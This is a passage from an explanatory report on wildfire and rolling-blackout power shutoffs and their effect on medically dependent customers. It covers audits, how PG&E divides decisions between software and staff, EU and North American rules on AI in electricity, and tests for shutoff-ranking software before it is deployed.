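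In two of the three utilities' territories, shutoffs were more frequent on poorer circuits. In one, they were more frequent on circuits where people were in worse health. The results were similar after Vilgalys adjusted for weather and population, so windier weather in poor places doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Across all three utilities combined, shutoffs caused more disruption on poorer circuits but less on circuits where people were in worse health.

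This doesn't show that utilities chose to cut off poor people, because power lines also started fires more often on poorer circuits, even after the adjustment for weather. One possible reason is older or badly maintained equipment, but Vilgalys couldn't test this because utilities don't publish what they spend on each circuit. If so, the utility should rebuild those lines rather than increase the vulnerability weight, which would keep power flowing through the lines most likely to start a fire.

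Vilgalys cites a seemingly conflicting study by Wibbenmeyer and Robertson, which found that places with high wildfire potential have more expensive homes and more older and white residents. Both findings can be true, because a county can have expensive hilltop houses as well as many tenants who struggle to pay the rent, and fire-prone areas are not the same as areas where a utility has cut the power.

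*De-energization as maladaptation* (2025), by researchers at the University of Chicago and three other universities, considers heat during shutoffs, a danger that Vilgalys's scores leave out. It examines how often shutoffs from October 2021 to September 2024 coincided with temperatures of at least 32°C (90°F), and describes people's exposure to both at once as uneven. A shutoff on such a hot day can endanger an old person who owns no medical equipment.

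Vilgalys's figures also show why counting customers isn't enough. Edison's shutoffs affected half as many customers in 2021 as in 2020, but the total time without power rose by a third. The average outage grew from about 20 hours to about 53. These averages are probably too high, because they assume that everyone on a circuit lost power for the whole shutoff. Even so, someone with a 24-hour battery may have been worse off in 2021 than in 2020.

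The medical baseline counts are a more direct measure of who depends on a machine than Vilgalys's two scores, neither of which measures this. About 4.5% of PG&E's residential customers were on medical baseline in December 2025, compared with 5.1% of the customers it cut off in May 2026 and about 6% of those on its October list. Shutoffs may fall more heavily on people with medical needs, or PG&E may just have been better at enrolling people in places where it often cuts the power. A health agency could find out by using insurance claims to compare the same areas, since claims don't depend on whom PG&E enrolls.

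Readers can rerun most of Vilgalys's analysis. According to the notes to *Replication code for Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*, the final dataset is public except for San Diego's circuit maps, which a data agreement protects.

### How to audit a shutoff

A proper audit would start by rebuilding the list of medically dependent customers who lost power, including those who lost it for only an hour or so. The auditor should identify the affected homes from meter records, which can show when each one lost and regained power, rather than from the utility's summary. The auditor should identify medical needs from every available source: medical baseline enrollment, self-certification, equipment flags, information on tenants with shared meters and, through a health agency, insurance claims.

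The auditor should next check the utility's data and notices, using meter records to confirm the reported times and phone companies' logs to see whether calls connected. The auditor should then call a random sample of customers and ask what they heard, when they heard it and what they were able to do. People who got only a notice on the door should make up a large part of the sample. The audit should begin soon after the shutoff, while customers still remember it, and stay open until the utility has filed its corrections.

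After that, the auditor should rerun the decision with other weights. The rerun must use the forecasts the utility had at the time, because it is unfair to blame an officer for wind that nobody predicted or to credit one for a lucky guess. The auditor could count a dependent customer 1, 10 and 100 times as much as anyone else, apply the weight to deaths as well as to inconvenience, and add an estimate for people who aren't registered. Most circuits will probably get the same answer every time, and the utility should have to explain each one that doesn't. An outsider can't rerun PG&E's decisions this way until the company publishes its death rate and adjustment factor.

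Tracing health outcomes is harder, and needs a health agency that can match addresses to deaths, ambulance calls and hospital visits. One shutoff will rarely be enough to find a pattern. If 5% of medical baseline customers die in a normal year, one would expect about 0.1 deaths in any three days among the 232 whom PG&E cut off in May 2026. Even a single death would be surprising, but it could easily be a coincidence. Among the 5,300 or so cut off in October, one would expect about two deaths in three days. Even if the shutoff doubled that to four, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

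The agency should therefore combine data from several years of shutoffs. It should also investigate each death individually, as a hospital does when a patient dies unexpectedly, to learn whether the equipment stopped, how long the backup lasted, and whether anyone came to the door. Investigators can discover a faulty battery or a locked gate from a single case, long before the problem shows up in the statistics.

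Finally, the auditor should compare the circuits that lost power with similar ones that kept it. After the 2019 shutoffs, Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed people who had lost power and matched them with people in similar neighbourhoods who had not. They were studying attitudes to climate policy, but the design would work just as well for health. The 2,802 customers whom PG&E warned in May 2026 but did not cut off would be a useful comparison group. The table uses made-up figures for ambulance calls per 1,000 registered customers.

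| | Same days a week earlier | During the shutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Warned but spared | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The outage probably accounts for three of the five extra calls in the group that lost power, because calls also rose by two in the group that kept it. Wind or smoke may have caused those two, or people may have hurt themselves while packing to leave. Without the second group, a reviewer would attribute all five extra calls to the outage.

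The spared circuits usually had milder weather, so the comparison is never perfect. It is fairest for homes on either side of the same switch, or on circuits just above or just below PG&E's fire threshold. The auditor can also use these pairs to test the claim that a shutoff prevented fires. If the spared lines stayed live in nearly the same wind, the auditor can count how many were damaged and how many of those started a fire.

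## Dividing the decision between software and people

An audit comes too late to help a patient who has already lost power because of a bad ranking. Utilities therefore have to decide in advance which steps software may carry out alone and who can overrule it.

### Who does what in a PG&E shutoff

At PG&E, software does most of the preparation for a fire shutoff, and people make the main decisions. The table combines PG&E's account of the May 2026 shutoff with the procedure it published in July 2024, parts of which may have changed since.

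| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mark out the dangerous area | Weather, ignition and fire-spread models | Meteorologists compare the results with outside forecasts and adjust the area |
| Find the circuits and switches | A mapping tool called PSPS Viewer | Specialists check for dangerous trees and unrepaired equipment |
| List the customers | A data platform | Staff add changes such as temporary generators |
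| Compare fire and outage harm | The risk-benefit tool | The officer in charge reviews the result |
| Decide | None | The officer decides, after hearing from the lead meteorologist |
| Send notices | The data platform prepares them | A senior manager authorises each round, but notices about restoration go out automatically after the weather all-clear |

PG&E built the data platform on Palantir software. The platform draws on more than 50 other systems, including maps and customer billing, and doesn't replace any of them. If a medical flag is out of date in the billing system, it will probably be out of date on the shutoff list too.

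Under the 2024 procedure, the officer approves the shutoff area before customers get their first notices and again before the cut. Just before the power goes off, staff meet to confirm, delay or cancel the cut for each part of the grid. The officer can let the commander of the emergency centre carry out the shutoff and, if the weather shifts, change the area. This saves time, but a commander who adds a circuit at the last minute may not have weighed the harm.

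People can overrule the risk-benefit tool in either direction. The lead meteorologist may recommend a cut even where the tool rates the outage as more harmful than the fire, and the officer may call off a shutoff that the tool's results support. The May shutoff shows little about how this works in practice, because the tool's results supported cutting the power on all 31 circuits. It is unclear how much freedom the officer has. PG&E writes that no single threshold forces a shutoff, but also that a high chance of ignition combined with a high chance of a catastrophic fire "will always warrant" one.

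The officer needs to hear from someone who represents the patients, as well as from the meteorologist about the wind. PG&E's emergency staff includes an adviser on access and functional needs, who belongs to the group that handles customer communication and support. The 2024 description of the final decision mentions the meteorology and operations teams but not this adviser. PG&E could include the adviser in that meeting to report how many people on each circuit have backup power that won't last through the shutoff.

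### When there is no time to ask anyone

An under-frequency relay disconnects a feeder before anyone could read a list of patients. People therefore have to make every moral choice beforehand, when they decide which feeders get relays and at what frequency each relay trips.

Lincoln's relays, for example, trip at three frequency levels. Feeders on the highest level lose power in every serious dip, while those on the lowest lose it only in the worst ones. The settings in effect rank neighbourhoods, even if the engineers who chose them considered only megawatts. A named manager should approve that ranking every year after seeing how many registered life-support users each feeder serves.

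Rolling blackouts leave a little more time, about 13 minutes at Duke Energy Carolinas. An operator can skip a circuit in that time, but the right to overrule is useful only if someone has already marked the circuits that need review.

### AI already in use on the grid

PG&E's machine-learning models of outages and ignitions helped set the area of the May 2026 shutoff. The company retrains both models every year and gives recent years more weight. Its main evidence that they work still comes from replays of past fires, which also guided its choice of cut-off. After a shutoff, PG&E also compares forecast and actual weather for each circuit, which tests the weather forecast but not the estimated chance that a line would have started a fire.

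Grid operators use machine learning mostly to forecast and to advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists applications in operating and planning grids like its own, and describes tools that could give real-time recommendations to control-room staff. ERCOT credits these techniques in general with better real-time decisions, but that is weak evidence that any particular tool makes blackouts shorter or safer.

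Automatic switching has a longer record. Many utilities have equipment that locates a fault, isolates it and reroutes power around it without waiting for an operator. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported that such systems had reduced the number of customers interrupted by a fault by 45% in the best case. These systems mostly follow programmed rules, and their task is easier than a shutoff model's because rerouting power helps some customers without taking power from others.

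| Use | Status | Evidence on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outages and ignitions at PG&E | In use | Replays of past fires |
| Simulating fire spread for PG&E | In use | Large errors in speed, and a poor match with the number of buildings that real fires destroyed |
| Rerouting power after a fault | In use at many utilities | Fewer customers interrupted |
| Rotating blackouts at Duke | In use since 2017 | Cut power in December 2022 but could not rotate the outages |
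| Controllers that learn by trial and error | Research | Good results on simulated networks |

Duke's rotation tool may not count as AI, but it is the best warning in the table because it failed in the kind of emergency Duke bought it for.

Announcements are much weaker evidence than any of these. In 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI tool for analysing outage reports. Such a tool could save staff hours of reading, but success at summarising reports wouldn't show that it was fit to choose whose power to cut.

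### European rules on AI in electricity supply

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include keeping technical documentation and enabling human oversight, according to *AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. An AI system used in electricity supply can be high-risk if it is a "safety component".

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed what that term means. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety also qualifies, whatever its maker says it is for. Otherwise, software used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify.

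The high-risk duties for electricity do not apply yet. Their start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a utility a reason to install its software before the deadline. Yearly retraining could then change how the software ranks circuits, and it is unclear whether that would count as a substantial modification.

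Whether triage software falls in the high-risk category depends partly on who operates it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines limit the category to operators that a government has designated as critical under a separate EU law. The same program would fall outside the category if a small distributor without that status used it, though an outage there is just as dangerous for someone on a ventilator.

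The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples for electricity:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures | Detecting anomalies for an operator to check |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site | Forecasting demand |
| | Warning the control room of a likely outage so that an operator can switch loads |

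Anomaly detection appears in both columns. The Commission seems to distinguish software that supports critical decisions from software that only adds information, but an operator in a hurry may treat both the same way.

A model that recommends fire shutoffs should count as a safety component under the new definition, because its purpose is to prevent deadly fires. Software that rotates blackouts is harder to classify. A utility could describe it as a way to share out cuts efficiently, but if it failed as Duke's did, it could leave patients without power for hours. That should bring it within the rule on dangerous failures. But McCann FitzGerald reads the draft guidelines as covering only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that protected patients but not power lines might then not be covered.

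The Commission wrote its draft before the new definition took effect. In *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the Florence School of Regulation expected a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by listing as high-risk the software that chooses whom to disconnect.

Some of this software may not be AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. An engineer's spreadsheet that multiplies the number of registered patients by a fixed weight probably doesn't do that, and neither does a relay. Either could still cut off power to the same patient as a machine-learning model.

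The Act also leaves open who pays when something goes wrong. The Florence School of Regulation notes that the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. EU rules on defective products now cover software, but for other kinds of harm, claimants must rely on national laws, which vary by country.

### Rules in North America

North American reliability bodies have so far addressed AI mainly through nonbinding guidance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC's mandatory standards require certified operators in that grid's control rooms, so a person is normally present, but they don't specify which homes a local utility should disconnect.

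In a March 2026 talk, Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, described AI as statistics and computing that "supports human decisions". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued principles for using AI in industrial equipment, which begin with understanding AI and considering its use, according to Wills's summary in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. The advice is reasonable, but a patient couldn't use it to challenge a shutoff.

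*Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a section of the Montana Code Annotated, requires the operator of AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The operator must do this "after deploying the system", so the law doesn't require a policy before the software takes control. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

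The law applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. *Definitions* (2025), another section of the Montana Code Annotated, excludes software that only does preparatory work for such a decision. A utility could argue that a tool like PG&E's is preparatory because an officer makes the final choice. But if the officer nearly always follows the tool, the tool looks more like a substantial factor.

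Montana's original bill required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", but the legislature removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The removed requirement would have been more useful than the policy requirement that survived. When Duke's software failed, its operators needed a quick way to restore customers' power, and a written policy would have been little help without one.

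An Ohio House committee has approved the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill that would also require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. Like Montana's law, it is mainly meant to limit government regulation of computing.

### The case for more automation

The simplest argument for letting software decide is speed. If grid frequency is falling, a slow decision can black out a whole region, including every hospital and every home with a ventilator. Software can also restore power quickly, and an automatic switch that works may help someone with ten minutes of battery left more than a careful officer would.

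Software is also more consistent than people. Two officers facing the same forecast may choose differently because one is tired or remembers a recent fire. A program gives the same answer each time, so an outsider can test it with thousands of made-up cases, far more than a human officer could work through.

The strongest argument for automation may be that it allows finer targeting. A computer can compare the battery life of hundreds of patients' devices in seconds, which no operator can do during a power shortage. If smart meters let a utility keep individual homes on, the utility must keep updating the list of those homes as batteries drain and people leave. Refusing to automate that work would mean giving up much of the protection this targeting offers.

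### The case against it

This precision depends on accurate records. PG&E's equipment flags never expire, so the software could keep the power on at a house whose patient has died. It could also cut off an unregistered patient next door. A local nurse might know about both patients. Software can repeat such mistakes across a whole territory before anyone notices.

Automation can also make a moral choice look like a technical setting. An officer who refused to consider ventilator users would have to defend that decision, but if a program gives them too little weight, the choice may go unnoticed for years. Outsiders can't check PG&E's adjustment factor for this mistake.

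Keeping a person in charge doesn't solve these problems if that person approves whatever appears on the screen. At two minutes per circuit, an officer would have needed about an hour to review the 31 circuits in May 2026, and would need ten hours to review 300. In a large shutoff, the officer has to trust the software on most circuits, and each approval that causes no trouble makes the officer more willing to approve the next.

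Careful review can also make the results worse. Suppose software makes the wrong choice on 10 of 100 circuits. A reviewer corrects six of those but also reverses nine of the 90 correct choices, leaving 13 mistakes instead of 10. Those 13 might still do less harm than the original 10 if the reviewer caught the most dangerous errors, so a utility needs to record what its reviewers change and what happens afterwards.

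Responsibility becomes harder to trace as more people and companies take part. If a patient dies because a registry entry was missing, the utility may blame the supplier of the data platform, which may blame the billing records. The officer can say that nobody mentioned the patient. A utility should name one person responsible for the weights and another responsible for the decision to disconnect, and it shouldn't be able to pass either duty to a supplier.

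The risks are much smaller when software offers help than when it takes power away. Mistakenly sending a nurse to a healthy household wastes an afternoon, so software can send help without approval. A person should check the reason before software removes someone from a protected list or moves their circuit up the order for disconnection. Where there is no time for that, as with relays, someone should approve the rule beforehand.

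### Testing software before it ranks customers or circuits

A utility should run seven tests before it lets software rank anyone. People who neither built nor sold the system should judge the results.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | An outsider can recalculate a circuit's rank from published numbers | The utility publishes only a final score |
| Remove and add medical flags | The estimated harm changes as the utility predicted in writing | The estimated number of deaths stays the same |
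| Replay past events | On events the designers never used, fewer patients outlast their backup than under the existing method, at no greater fire risk | The software does well only on events that shaped it |
| Simulate missing data | The software marks the affected circuits and refers them to a person | The software treats a blank as "no patients" |
| Run beside human operators | Over a full season, independent reviewers rate its choices at least as highly as the operators' and find no serious unexplained error | Reviewers find a serious error that nobody can explain |
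| Log every override | Every entry has a name, a time and a reason, and staff catch most deliberately planted errors | Staff approve the planted errors |
| Switch the software off | Staff restore power before the shortest backup on the circuit runs out | Someone stays disconnected because the software is down |

The utility should publish the death rate, the value it puts on lost power and the extra weight for medical need. Home visits guard against false enrolment better than keeping these figures secret. The utility can withhold patient counts for very small sections of line and give them to the regulator instead.

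To test how the tool uses medical flags, the tester runs the same circuit with its real flags, with none and with extra ones. If PG&E's tool works as its formulas describe, it would fail, because removing every flag would lower the weighted customer minutes but leave the estimated deaths unchanged. A flag can reasonably raise the harm of a fire as well as the harm of a shutoff, because someone who can't get out of bed can't flee, so the utility should write down its prediction before the test.

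Finding rare errors takes many replayed cases. If software misses a dangerous circuit 5% of the time, it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent cases without a miss. The tester needs 59 such cases without a miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Circuits in the same storm aren't independent, so the tester needs cases from several storms. The replays should also include days when the utility left the power on.

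**Missing data.** Suppose two circuits have 1,000 customers each, and the software gives medically dependent customers a weight of 50 and all others a weight of 1. The first circuit has 40 medically dependent customers and a score of 2,960. The second has ten and a score of 1,490, so the software would cut the second. If the medical data for the first circuit fail to load and the software reads the blank as zero, that circuit's score drops to 1,000. The software would then cut the first circuit, which has four times as many medically dependent customers. The tester should simulate this failure, and should also delay new registrations by two months, assign some homes to the wrong circuit and freeze the weather data.

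During this trial, the software runs beside operators but controls no switches, and operators don't see its output until they have made their own choice. Otherwise its suggestions could influence them, and their agreement would prove little. Reviewers should compare the choices without knowing which came from the software. A quiet season such as PG&E's in 2022 would provide no fire shutoffs to compare, so the utility would have to extend the trial or add realistic exercises.

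The log should record when staff approve the software's decisions as well as when they override them, because otherwise nobody can calculate how often staff disagree with the software. Having no overrides could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A utility can find out which by planting errors. PG&E's 2024 procedure calls for a discussion-based exercise and a more realistic one before July each year, and either would be a good time to hide a wrongly ranked circuit among the correct ones.

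The right fallback if the software fails depends on the kind of power cut. In fire weather, neither turning everything off nor leaving everything on is safe, so staff should return to the last list that a person approved and check it against live weather reports. In a rolling blackout, they need a written rota and a way to restore each circuit by hand. Relays should keep working on their own settings even if every central computer fails. Duke's failure showed that the test has to include restoring power.

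A pass applies only to the version tested, so the utility should repeat the flag, replay, missing-data and switch-off tests after every retraining or major update. It should also keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.
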